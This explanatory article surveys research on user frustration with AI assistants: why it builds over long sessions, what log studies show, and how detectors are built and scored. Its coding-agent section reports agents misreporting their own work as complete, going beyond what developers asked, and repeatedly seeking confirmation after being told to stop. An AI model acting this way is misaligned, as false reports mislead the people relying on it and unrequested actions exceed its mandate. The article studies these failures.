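# Adapting AI Assistants to User Frustration in Long Conversations

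## What is user frustration, and why does it build up in a long session?

User frustration is the negative state that arises when an obstacle keeps a person from a goal they are pursuing with software. Researchers on human-computer interaction have long studied it in connection with crashes, lost work and confusing menus. With an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, the obstacle is often a reply that answers a different question, ignores a condition or buries one useful line in a page of text. People usually respond by writing another message, so the conversation itself may contain signs of frustration. The assistant could notice these signs and change how it replies, for example by being briefer.

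People disagree about whether an AI assistant should adapt to a user's frustration, and the disagreement mixes three separate questions: whether software can detect frustration from what people type, whether adapting replies helps people get more done or feel better, and whether it is acceptable for a program to infer a mood that the user has not stated. A detector could work well but trigger replies that help nobody, and an adaptation could help users who would still object to the inference behind it. When a user writes "shorter", the assistant can shorten its reply without inferring how they feel.

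Early work on detecting frustration used telephone calls. In *Prosody-Based Automatic Detection of Annoyance and Frustration in Human-Computer Dialog*, Ang, Dhillon and colleagues (2002) trained a classifier on calls to automated travel-booking lines, relying mainly on prosody, meaning the pitch, loudness and timing of speech. A phone system can use such a classifier to decide which callers to pass to a human operator. In *Toward Detecting Emotions in Spoken Dialogs*, Lee and Narayanan (2005) used recordings from a commercial call centre and added the callers' words and their rejections and repetitions, but merged anger and frustration into one "negative" class. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) described frustration to a general-purpose language model and asked it to label conversations with an appointment-booking system. In *Beyond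 Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT conversations, which have no voice to analyse and no fixed task.

### Frustration and its neighbours

Research on dialogue systems uses "frustration" to mean a feeling. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues define it as an emotional state that results when an obstacle prevents the satisfaction of a need, a definition they take from the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz. Berkowitz was revising a 1939 theory that tied frustration to aggression and used the word for the blocking event. According to Hertzum and Hornbæk (2023), in *Frustration*, his revision shifts the focus to the negative feeling that the event causes. But in Berkowitz's own summary in *Frustration-aggression hypothesis* (1989), frustrations lead to aggression to the degree that they "arouse negative affect", which leaves the word closer to the event than to the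 feeling.

A user who writes "I've told you twice I can't install anything and it still won't run" has a goal, an obstacle and a feeling about it. A user who writes "Not quite, I wanted the totals by month" is expressing dissatisfaction, the judgment that a reply failed to meet their needs, which may come with no visible emotion. Saito and colleagues do call dissatisfaction an affective reaction, but they tie it to whether the reply met the user's needs and distinguish it from sentiment, which is only the positive or negative tone of the words. "My landlord sent me a disgusting letter, help me answer it" is full of negative sentiment, but it doesn't express dissatisfaction with the assistant, which hasn't replied yet.

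Frustration can turn into anger, a hostile emotion that usually has a target ("You stupid machine"), but it doesn't have to. In *A model for computer frustration*, Bessière, Newhagen and colleagues (2006) treat frustration as an appraisal that comes before a full emotion. Anger may follow, or anxiety, guilt or shame, and a user who clears the obstacle quickly may even feel exhilarated. According to *Chapter 9* of a university textbook, Berkowitz's research found that negative feeling in general predicted anger better than a blocked goal did.

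Fatigue is a declining willingness or ability to read, type and correct as a session goes on. A tired user might write, "fine, use whichever one, I can't read any more of this tonight." Ang and colleagues gave fatigue a separate label. Their annotators assigned 49,553 labels, including 3,777 "annoyed", 358 "frustrated" and 328 "tired". In text, fatigue is easy to confuse with frustration because both can make messages shorter. A tired user may also stop correcting mistakes, which looks like contentment.

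### Why it builds

According to Bessière and colleagues, frustration is useful at first. When software does something unexpected, a small rise in arousal shifts the user's attention from the task to the obstacle. If the user cannot get past it, each new failure raises arousal further. Beyond a certain level, performance gets worse and the agitation becomes a problem in itself. Their example is a novice who keeps retyping the same wrong command and getting the same error message. Frustration also depends on expectation, so a person who never expected to succeed has less to be frustrated about.

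The loop is a theory, but the researchers also collected data from diaries in which 144 people recorded frustrating events as they happened. Frustration with a single incident depended mainly on the situation, such as the importance of the task and the time lost. According to Hertzum and Hornbæk's summary, these factors explained 16% of the variation between people in frustration with an incident, but only 7% in frustration over the whole session. Attitudes to computers and self-efficacy (a person's belief in their own abilities) explained more of the variation for the session (14%) than for the incident (5%). Two people can therefore be in quite different states after the same series of bad replies.

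Repetition probably makes frustration worse. Hertzum and Hornbæk asked 234 people to log every frustrating episode during an hour of ordinary computer use. Participants said that 84% of the episodes had happened to them before, and they could not resolve 26%. The median rating was 7 on a nine-point scale of frustration, and the researchers think that recurrence and lack of control raised it, though they did not test this directly. Ang and colleagues' study of the phone calls is consistent with this, since callers were rarely frustrated in their first five utterances and more often frustrated after the system had made an error.

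### What the assistant has to work with

The way chat assistants handle a conversation also causes frustration to build up. The language model behind the assistant writes each reply from the text in its input and does not itself retain the exchange afterwards. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, calls the interface stateless, meaning that the application sends the full conversation again with every new message. (An option in beta testing avoids this by storing the conversation briefly.) Each reply becomes part of the next input, as Anthropic's *Context windows* explains. When a conversation grows very long, a summary can replace its earlier parts.

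A mistake from the second turn is normally still in the model's input at the twelfth, along with the user's complaints about it. Typed messages carry no tone of voice, so the model can infer the user's mood only from the words and their number, order and punctuation.

An assistant's earlier replies influence its later ones. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had a second model check 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 real conversations for errors and habits carried over from earlier replies. It flagged 104 replies (14.3%), spread across 59 of the conversations. The most common problem was "intent override", in which the model persists with an earlier answer even though the user has corrected it or added new details. In one example of carried-over code, a user asked for a program that used one method, then wrote "use t-SNE instead". The new program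 had a bug because it kept a setting that belonged to the old method.

The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated filler of the same length and generated 96 of the flagged replies again. The second model found the fault in none of them. Because generation involves chance, some would probably have been clean on any second attempt, but chance alone doesn't easily explain all 96. The fault seems to come more from the content of the old replies than from the length of the history. Old replies also affect the length of new ones. When Huang and colleagues replaced each old reply with a one-sentence summary, new replies were roughly 25% shorter, because models with the full text tended to rehash it. Long replies already in the conversation therefore make it harder for a user to get shorter ones.

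Accuracy also falls when users spread a task over several turns. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), mean accuracy across eight models was 36.3 percentage points lower for these tasks than for the same tasks stated in one message. Adding a clarification that changed nothing about the task lowered accuracy by another 4.4 points. On programming tasks, however, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 stayed at 85% or above in every multi-turn condition. *TurnFlow* (2026) took conversations in which models consistently failed and put all the user's facts and conditions into a single prompt, which made a substantial share solvable. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reports from earlier research that models commit to a wrong interpretation early and then rely on it too much, which may partly explain these results. These tests use constructed conversations. In real ones, Huang and colleagues judged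 36.4% of user messages to be largely self-contained, so an early misreading may do less harm.

### A session of twelve turns

An invented session illustrates this. A user who wants a small program sends six messages, and an assistant replies to each. The first reply (turn 2) contains a long explanation and eighty lines of code that require the user to install an outside package. At turn 4 the assistant apologises and switches to a different package. At turn 6 it finally writes a version without one, which takes ninety lines. At turn 8 it adds a feature the user requested, reprints everything and asks whether to add an undo option. At turn 10 it treats the user's answer as a rejection of the whole script and writes a new, longer one. At turn 12 it cuts the explanation but leaves the code as long as before.

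| Turn | The user's message | Sign of frustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Write a short Python script that puts today's date in front of every file name in a folder. I can't install anything on this machine." | None |
| 3 | "It has to run without installing anything." | Only through context: the wording is calm, but the user is repeating a condition that the reply ignored |
| 5 | "That's three times I've said it. Nothing to install. This is really annoying." | Open |
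| 7 | "OK, that runs. Can it skip hidden files?" | None |
| 9 | "no" | Ambiguous: it may simply answer the question about the undo option |
| 11 | "shorter" | Only through context: "short" was in the original request, and the user has stopped writing sentences |

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues made a similar distinction in the instructions they wrote for their language model. They listed profanity, hostility and complaints as direct cues, and repeated requests, rejected suggestions and long unresolved conversations as subtler ones. The subtler cues can mislead, because people arranging an appointment may say "no" to one time slot after another without being frustrated. Every method the researchers tried had trouble with such negotiations. The annotators who labelled the phone calls for Ang and colleagues had similar difficulty with utterances that were only "Yes" or "No".

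Turn 11 closely resembles a real exchange in the ChatGPT data that Saito and colleagues analysed. A user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop, received one and replied "SHORTER". The user marked the bio as dissatisfying, but we don't know whether they were frustrated. Other users in the same data wrote very similar messages and reported no dissatisfaction. A careful reader could well move turn 11 into the ambiguous group. Human judges often disagree on such cases. The three experts who labelled the booking conversations for Hernandez Caralt and colleagues had an agreement score of 0.48, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

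### How to score a detector

Suppose a detector processes 100 messages, 20 of which come from frustrated users. The base rate, the share of messages that come from frustrated users, is 20%. The detector flags 25 messages, of which 15 are from frustrated users and ten are false alarms. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of frustrated messages that it finds, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 67% here and drops sharply if either one is low. Both matter because a detector can score well on one and badly on the other. The keyword list that Hernandez Caralt and colleagues had in service had 100% precision but only 1% recall.

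Many detectors produce a score, and scores above a chosen threshold count as flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises this trade-off across all thresholds in one number. A detector that assigns scores at random has a precision close to the base rate at any threshold, so its expected area equals the base rate. For the English conversations that Saito and colleagues studied, chance is therefore 17.8%, the share of user messages that followed a reply the user had marked as dissatisfying.

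How often a flag is correct also depends on the base rate. The detector in the example wrongly flags ten of the 80 messages from users who are not frustrated, or 12.5%. If only 20 of 1,000 messages came from frustrated users, it would still catch 15 of those 20, but it would also raise about 122 false alarms. Precision would fall from 60% to 11%, with roughly eight false alarms for every frustrated message caught.

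## What frustrates people in real sessions with assistants?

Estimates of how common frustration is in real sessions depend on what researchers count. In recent studies of conversation logs, the share of user messages with some negative sign ranges from about 7% to about half. The low figure is for messages with a negative tone, and the high one is for all messages that correct, reject or interrupt the assistant. None of the large studies asked people how they felt while typing, so they mostly measure pushback and dissatisfaction, and frustration is inferred from those.

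### Pushback against coding agents

The most detailed evidence comes from programming. Coding agents are assistants that edit files and run commands themselves, and their logs preserve what developers type to them. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories (a repository holds the code of one project). Of these, 14,789 were chat histories that developers had saved as files with a tool called SpecStory and published on GitHub. The other 5,785 came from an early release of the dataset described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). Tang and colleagues looked for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and counted only those in which the developer objected or corrected the agent in the chat.

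GPT-5.4, a language model, did the labelling in two stages. In the first, it read each session as a whole, because a complaint in turn 8 may make sense only next to an instruction in turn 3. It wrote up each episode with quotations and turn numbers, producing 29,896 candidates. The researchers read 100 of them and found two recurring errors. Sometimes the model marked the agent's work as faulty although the developer had shown no displeasure. At other times it recorded a failure that the log could not establish, such as a skipped task that the agent may have carried out outside the recorded chat.

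They therefore added a second stage, in which the model checked whether the quotations supported each record. It kept 16,118 records, or 53.9%. It discarded 58% of the rest because of gaps in the log. The other 42%, nearly one in five of all candidates by the model's count, described a complaint that the developer had not made. Two experts checked 200 of the records it kept and judged 93% of them genuine.

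An episode could have more than one label, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Example | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a condition the developer had stated | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | Declared a feature complete that then failed in use | 22.6% |
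| Wrote faulty code | Added a test that expected the wrong year | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | Treated errors in particular files as a cache problem | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | Changed a slide's format when the developer had only asked about it | 10.2% |
| Issued faulty commands | Used a command separator that the developer's system did not accept | 2.9% |

The invented session, in which the user could not install anything, is an example of the problem in the table's first row. In about 74% of the cases in that row, the labelling model attributed the failure to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after developers had repeatedly told them to stop. Developers more often contributed to misread intentions, 44% of which began with a gap in the developer's request.

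In 90.5% of these episodes, the developer wasted effort and lost trust, but there was no lasting damage. The logs showed a resolution in only 1,504 episodes (9.3%). In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after an explicit correction. It corrected itself in 3.0%, and the developer took over in 5.5%.

The remaining 90.7% of episodes have unknown outcomes, and many may have ended well, because developers report failures more readily than they confirm successes. The 91.5% figure partly follows from the definition of an episode, which requires pushback and so excludes mistakes that an agent caught before anyone complained.

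SWE-chat reports a much higher rate of pushback. Its September 2026 release contains over 229,000 user prompts from almost 18,000 sessions in more than 700 repositories. The developers had installed Entire.io, a tool that records sessions with coding agents, and had agreed to publish the logs. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each prompt with the conversation before it and sorted pushback into corrections, rejections and failure reports. In a correction, developers supply missing information or redirect the agent. In a rejection, they refuse or undo the work without saying what to do instead, and in a failure report, they say the result is broken.

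Baumann and colleagues calculated rates only for sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which make up about 69% of the dataset. Developers pushed back in 45.7% of prompts and interrupted the agent while it was working in another 4.5%, for a total of 50.2%. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Papers that cite the April release, including Tang and colleagues', report 41% for pushback and 5% for interruptions. The dataset has since more than tripled and draws on many more projects, so the higher pushback rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents got worse. Within the September data, the rates stayed fairly stable from January onwards.

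The 50% figure is better read as a measure of how often developers steer an agent than of how often they are frustrated with it. A model that rated each session's success from 0 to 100 gave 87.5% of these sessions at least 50, which would be surprising if half of all prompts expressed frustration. Tang and colleagues found only about five episodes per 100 user messages in command-line sessions, many of them from the early SWE-chat release. Part of the gap must come from the counting rules. One episode can contain several messages of pushback, and Tang and colleagues excluded anything doubtful. Baumann and colleagues' "correction" also covers developers who change their own minds ("actually, let's do X instead"), which doesn't imply that the agent made a mistake or that the developer was annoyed. Their labels are also rough. The model that assigned them matched the human answer on whether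 a prompt was pushback for 79 of 100 prompts, while two human annotators agreed on 94%.

### Friction and feedback in general chat

The largest study outside programming is *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which covers 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis with Clio, a tool in which a model labels conversations and researchers see only grouped results. The researchers defined friction as any event that impedes or slows the user's progress, and the model found it in 49.7% of conversations.

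In 42.0% of the conversations with friction, the trouble had no single source. Typically, the user left something out and the model then filled the gap incorrectly. The model alone was the source in 38.6%, usually because it could not do the task, and the user alone in 19.4%. Most people tried to fix the problem. They corrected the misunderstanding or supplied what was missing in 49.7% of conversations with friction, and repeated or reworded the request in 22.3%.

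The friction was productive, meaning that it led to clarification, refinement or learning, in 81.5% of conversations where the user challenged the model's reasoning and in 80.3% where the user asked for a simpler output. It was productive less often when the user reworded the request without changing its substance. These figures don't show that asking for something simpler works better, because people may do so when the problem is easier to begin with. The labels also had little testing. The researchers adjusted the instructions for each label until the model's labels matched their own judgments on ten conversations, and they report no accuracy on new ones.

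*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined single messages in two older public collections of chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat users got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs, while many LMSYS users had come to compare models. The researchers read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. A message could praise the reply or give one of four kinds of negative feedback: rewording the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, or asking for something the reply had left out.

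In the WildChat sample, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, and so did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Later messages were often negative, and praise was rare. The sample is tiny, though, and the feedback categories are broad enough to include requests for more detail, which can be an ordinary next step. The LMSYS conversations are a poor guide to how common feedback is, because an earlier team had selected them as containing feedback.

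Liu and colleagues found such feedback to be a noisy signal for training models. It was hard to detect automatically. When GPT-4o-mini labelled the full conversations, it had a precision of 61% and a recall of 36%. Praise could also be misleading, because some users thanked the model for going along with a harmful request.

The researchers then tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. For replies that had drawn negative feedback, they had GPT-4o-mini write replacements, using either the original request alone or the request plus the user's complaint. They trained two small models on each set of replacements. On MT-Bench, a test of 80 short two-part questions, including the complaints improved results in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, it worsened them in all four. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model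 trained to infer unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

### Tone, satisfaction and whether people return

Most pushback may be calm. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks in 2025. The logs contained about 6,300 conversations and 36,000 user messages. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the sentiment of every message after the first in each conversation. At first it often rated pasted error messages as negative, so the researchers had a model separate out the developers' own words and rated those again.

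About 7% of all user messages were labeled negative, 1% positive and 75% neutral. The rest were opening messages, which had no reply to react to. Only 0.2% were extremely negative, such as "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!". In a manual check, people agreed with 85% of the negative labels. Users rated only 0.6% of turns with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The Google tool and Claude Code differ in many ways, but the gap between 7% negative tone and 46% pushback suggests that developers usually correct an assistant without sounding upset.

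Satisfaction is harder to judge from a log because a rater has to infer it. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) sampled 378 coding conversations with more than one exchange from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. A DeepSeek model scored the user's satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5, and human reviewers agreed in over 87% of cases. Average satisfaction was highest for database questions (3.99) and lowest for debugging configurations (2.69).

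Scores fell as conversations got longer, and longer conversations were more often about fixing bugs. Bug fixing was the main task in 11.5% to 15.1% of conversations with two to four exchanges, 25.5% of those with five, and 71.4% of those with fourteen. The models failed to comply fully with 62% of requests to fix bugs and 71% of messages that questioned an earlier reply, compared with 46% of requests for information. Once satisfaction had dropped, it rarely recovered. Most of these conversations involved models from 2023, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current assistants.

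*How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is relevant to whether frustrated people use an assistant less. The researchers collected the full ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates, a total of 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. GPT-4o gave each message one of 42 labels, and its agreement scores with human coders on the five broad categories ranged from 0.75 to 0.91. The researchers then used each student's mix of message types in one week to predict how much that student used ChatGPT the next week.

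With other kinds of message held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in frustrated messages was associated with about 12 fewer interactions the following week. Revised prompts had a similar association. Apologies from ChatGPT were associated with about 31 more interactions, which Ammari and colleagues take as a sign that students value seeing a mistake acknowledged and repaired. But a heavy assignment could raise or lower use regardless of ChatGPT's replies, and 36 students are a small sample for 42 predictors.

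In a second analysis, students who got more inconsistent answers kept using ChatGPT longer, which seems to contradict the first analysis, but the evidence is weak. The second analysis assumed that students quit when their donated histories ended, although every history had to end by the time it was donated, even if the student kept using ChatGPT afterward. It also used 23 predictors for 36 people. The data therefore support a link between frustration and lighter use the next week, but they cannot show which students stopped using ChatGPT. At Google, developers whose messages were more negative in one four-week period were less likely to return in the next, with a correlation of only 0.15.

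### What the logs leave out

Some of the most frustrated people may not show up in the data. A developer who sees a small bug can fix it by hand without mentioning it. Tang and colleagues expect their data to miss such bugs more often than broken conditions, which tend to provoke a written complaint, so the 38% share for broken conditions may be somewhat inflated.

Users can also put up with errors quietly. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot study that collected people's notes alongside their conversations, describes a participant who sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5. The transcript looked like a success, but the participant wrote in the notes that the answers were wrong about 10% of the time. Another participant stopped after a long coding session because carrying on "felt like it was too much work".

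People who leave altogether are a bigger gap in the data. SWE-chat receives a log only when the developer saves some work to the project, so a session abandoned in frustration may never appear. Baumann and colleagues estimated that if these missing sessions made up 10% of the total and all scored zero, the average success score would fall from 73.2 to 65.9, and at 30% to 51.2. Shao and colleagues recorded restarts in only 0.8% of conversations with friction, but they could detect only restarts within the same chat. Several of the 16 users interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) described starting again or trying a different model when a conversation went wrong.

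The people in the logs also differ from typical users. Both coding datasets depend on developers who chose to make their sessions public, and about 16% of SWE-chat sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. The Google study left out anyone with ten or fewer requests. Leaving out users who quit probably makes frustration look rarer than it is. The effect of studying enthusiasts is harder to guess, since they may be more patient or more demanding than other people.

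### Recurring causes and the effect of session length

Across these studies, users are repeatedly frustrated when the assistant ignores a condition they stated or guesses wrong about something they left open. Failed fixes prolong the trouble, especially when the assistant has said that everything works. In coding, Tang and colleagues found that episodes per user message declined between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken conditions and false reports made up a growing share of the remaining episodes.

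The importance of forgetting is less clear. Ten of the 16 people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* said a main problem was loss of context, in which the assistant gradually drifts from the original goal, but it caused only 4.3% of episodes in Tang and colleagues' data. People may remember such failures especially well, which would explain part of the gap. The labels could also contribute, because a user may see an ignored instruction as forgetting while the labelling model labels it as failure to follow instructions. That model matched the experts' judgment of the cause only 72% of the time.

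Longer sessions contain more signs of frustration. In the Google data, conversations with negative sentiment had about ten user messages on average, compared with four for neutral ones. Some of that gap would arise by chance, even if the average user did not become more irritable during the conversation. About 8% of the messages that received a rating were negative, and a single negative message among neutral ones makes a conversation's average negative. If every rated message had the same 8% chance of being negative, a conversation with three rated messages would have a 23% chance of containing at least one negative message, and a conversation with nine would have a 55% chance.

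Failure also makes sessions longer, because users have to send another message after each bad reply. Sessions were also longer for higher-stakes tasks in Shao and colleagues' data, averaging 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for those with the highest stakes. Zhang and colleagues mostly compare separate conversations of different lengths, so their figures cannot distinguish the effect of time spent in a conversation from the effect of a hard bug.

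Repeated failure is the better-supported explanation. One student in Ammari and colleagues' data, working on a piece of assembly code, wrote "all these dont work" and later "doesnt work, its a differnt sequence", while ChatGPT kept apologising without producing a working fix. When Tang and colleagues found an episode of pushback in one session, the next session in the same repository contained one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% otherwise. Starting a new session resets the length of the conversation but doesn't solve the problem. However, the pattern may arise because some projects produce more complaints than others, and the researchers measured pushback, not feelings.

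Long sessions could still add to frustration by tiring people. *RecalibrateGPT* (2026) collected 96 examples of corrections that 12 near-daily users of assistants often retyped. A researcher found signs of fatigue in their answers, and these clustered around breakdowns over several turns, so length and failure occur together here too. Separating their effects would require comparing the same people at the same point in a session, with and without earlier failures, which none of these studies does.

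## How well can software detect frustration?

Software can detect frustration fairly well when it has the text of a whole conversation about a narrow task, such as booking an appointment. It does much worse on single messages in open-ended chat, especially when researchers check its results against users' own reports. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of methods, testing keyword lists, tone classifiers, signs of conversational breakdown and prompted language models on the same data.

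The study used 555 real conversations from one week of a company's automated call-handling service. In 270 of them the system negotiated an appointment time, and in the other 285 it routed the caller to a department. The detectors received only text, and callers used roughly three words per turn. About a third of the conversations had a frustrated user.

In the table, precision and recall refer to frustrated conversations. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for frustrated conversations and one for the others. A program that never reported frustration would still have a macro-F1 of about 0.40, because most of the conversations were not frustrated and it would label those correctly.

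| Method | Text it received | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Each new user message | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Sentiment classifier | Last user message | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Sentiment classifier | Whole conversation | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Breakdown features | Whole conversation | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | Whole conversation | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
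| GPT-4o, two examples | Whole conversation | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no examples | Whole conversation | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, two examples | Whole conversation | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The three experts who labelled the conversations agreed only moderately at first (0.48), then settled their differences. A high score therefore means that a detector matched the label they settled on, which may differ from what the caller felt. The company's researchers supplied both the experts' guidelines and the language models' prompt, so some of the language models' lead may come from using the same definition of frustration as the experts.

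### Keywords, tone and signs of breakdown

The company's keyword list contained profanity, insults and words for negative emotion, and a single match marked a conversation as frustrated. The data had about 180 frustrated conversations, so a recall of 1% means the list identified one or two of them. Its perfect precision is based on those one or two matches, so it is weak evidence of how the list would perform elsewhere.

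Keywords were far less precise in a much larger test. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) used text patterns to search 1.5 million user messages from the LMSYS-Chat-1M collection for hostile language. A language model judged a sample of the matches and classified only 11.5% of the profanity matches and 30% of the insult matches as hostile remarks that users had addressed to the assistant in their own voice. Many of the others came from fiction, quotations and pasted material. The patterns also missed some hostile remarks. A human reader found four among 29 messages that neither the patterns nor a separate content filter had flagged. Hostility differs from frustration, but a frustration detector that relies on swear words would produce the same kinds of false matches.

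Sentiment classifiers are small language models that sort text into positive and negative. Emotion classifiers choose from a list such as anger, fear and joy. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues counted negative sentiment as frustration, along with emotions such as anger and disgust. These classifiers did best with only the caller's last message, and the sentiment classifier did much worse with the whole conversation.

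Sentiment and emotion classifiers can misjudge frustration, mainly because they assign one label to all the text, no matter who is speaking. An automated system that keeps saying "I'm sorry" makes the conversation look negative even if the caller is calm. When given full conversations, one sentiment classifier flagged 92% of the frustrated ones but also 89% of the others. One emotion classifier found no frustration in any full conversation, presumably because the system's neutral sentences diluted whatever the callers had expressed. Some classifiers also reacted to "uh" and "ah".

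Breakdown features measure whether the conversation is making progress, regardless of emotion. The researchers calculated ten of them, including the number of turns, message length and the similarity between consecutive user messages. They measured similarity both by comparing meaning, using numerical representations of the sentences, and by calculating the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words two messages share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. In turns 3 and 5 of the invented session about renaming files, the user tells the assistant that they can't install anything. The two messages share only "it" and "to" out of 18 distinct words, for a Jaccard index of 0.11, so a detector would need to compare meaning to detect the repetition.

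A simple statistical classifier combined the features and reached a macro-F1 of 0.71, better than any of the tone classifiers. It still missed more than half of the frustrated conversations. The comparison slightly favors this classifier, because the researchers fitted it to their own data but used the tone classifiers without further training.

### Prompted language models and context

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024, needed no training for the task. Their prompt described frustration and its signs, explained the phone system's purpose, and included the conversation with each line marked as the user's or the system's. When given only the last user message and no examples, they reached macro-F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.63, about the same as the sentiment classifier, so nearly all of their advantage came from the context. A language model can recognise that "after six" is a condition,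 that the system then offered an earlier time, and that the caller is now repeating the condition. It can also discount the system's apologies. The language models did poorly in conversations of up to three turns, where there was little context.

Adding two worked examples to the prompt barely changed GPT-4o's overall score (macro-F1), but its recall fell from 96% to 66% while its precision rose from 74% to 92%. Small changes to a prompt can therefore make a detector miss more frustration but raise fewer false alarms, and this shift may not be visible in macro-F1 alone.

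Long negotiations over appointment times caused false alarms for different reasons in different detectors. A sentiment classifier reacts to the negative words, while the breakdown features pick up repetition and a lack of progress. The language models made mistakes even with a prompt to expect some back and forth over booking. The keyword list avoided these false alarms only because it flagged almost nothing. A patient negotiation often differs from a failing one in whether the system took account of what the caller had said, which can't be judged from a string of "no" answers.

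The conversations are internal company data, so outside researchers can't easily repeat the comparison with newer models. A more recent paper, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), also found that a language model agreed well with human observers. Two trained research assistants labelled 500 customer-service chats at Alibaba without seeing the model's labels. Agreement between the model and the humans' final labels was above 0.8 on every measure, including customer sentiment. But the model sometimes missed mild frustration that the humans inferred from experience. For example, the humans knew that customers asking about a failed promotion are usually a little annoyed, even when their wording is neutral.

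### What the voice adds

In a 2002 study of travel-booking calls, Ang and colleagues used decision trees, which classify by applying a series of simple tests, to separate annoyed or frustrated utterances from the rest. They weighted the results so that guessing would score 50%.

Prosody alone reached 71.1% accuracy, close to the rate at which one human labeller matched another (72.6%). Slow speech and high pitch were associated with frustration. The words alone reached 65.6%. A label recording whether the caller was repeating or correcting something was nearly as accurate as prosody, at 69.8% by itself, and combining the two raised accuracy to 75.2%. However, humans supplied that label, and a working system would have to detect repetitions and corrections itself.

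Many voice assistants convert speech to text before a language model processes it, which discards the tone. Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Voice Matter?*, examined the effect of losing tone in automated follow-up calls to eye patients. About 59% of the patients' turns were only one or two words long. In two calls, patients gave the same answer, "Some of the time", and the annotators, who could hear the recordings, labelled one frustrated and the other not.

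The researchers tested five language models on 714 turns from 30 calls, including 39 one-word answers that annotators had labelled frustrated. Each model detected only three or four of these from the transcript. Adding the agent's preceding question helped little. In a test on six of the calls, it raised the number detected from two out of 21 to between three and five.

Hearing the audio helped only some models, and only with certain prompts. When told to pay attention to how the patient spoke, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 23 of the 39 frustrated one-word answers, but it also wrongly flagged 77 of the 278 that were not frustrated, so only 23% of its flags on one-word answers were correct. With a neutral prompt, it caught four. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model, caught only four even when told to pay attention to how the patient spoke, so a company that upgrades its model could lose this ability without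 noticing.

Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, found a similar weakness under controlled conditions. They wrote a neutral and a frustrated version of each of 353 questions and tasks, and had a speech synthesiser read each version in both a neutral and a frustrated voice. They then told eight audio-capable models to ignore the content and judge only the tone. When the wording was neutral, no model labelled the frustrated voice as frustrated in more than 3.1% of clips. Frustrated wording led the models to report frustration in 40% to 75% of clips.

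The frustrated voice was synthetic and fairly mild, but human listeners classified excerpts correctly in 65.3% of judgments. Seven of the eight models also recognised strong anger acted by humans at least 73% of the time, so they can use tone when it is obvious. In the two models whose internals the researchers could inspect, a simple classifier identified the frustrated version from the early audio-processing stages about two times in three. By the stage where the model produces its answer, the classifier's accuracy had fallen to 61% in one model and to 54%, close to chance, in the other. These models seem to detect mild frustration in the voice but make little use of it.

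### Tests against users' own ratings

The results above compare detectors with observers' labels. Detectors do much worse when the labels come from users, although the studies that use such labels measure dissatisfaction, not frustration. Saito and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 single messages from ChatGPT users and asked whether each user was dissatisfied with the previous reply. The area under its precision-recall curve was 25.9%, against 17.8% for chance. BERT-small, a tiny model the researchers trained on roughly 500 labelled messages, reached 33.1%.

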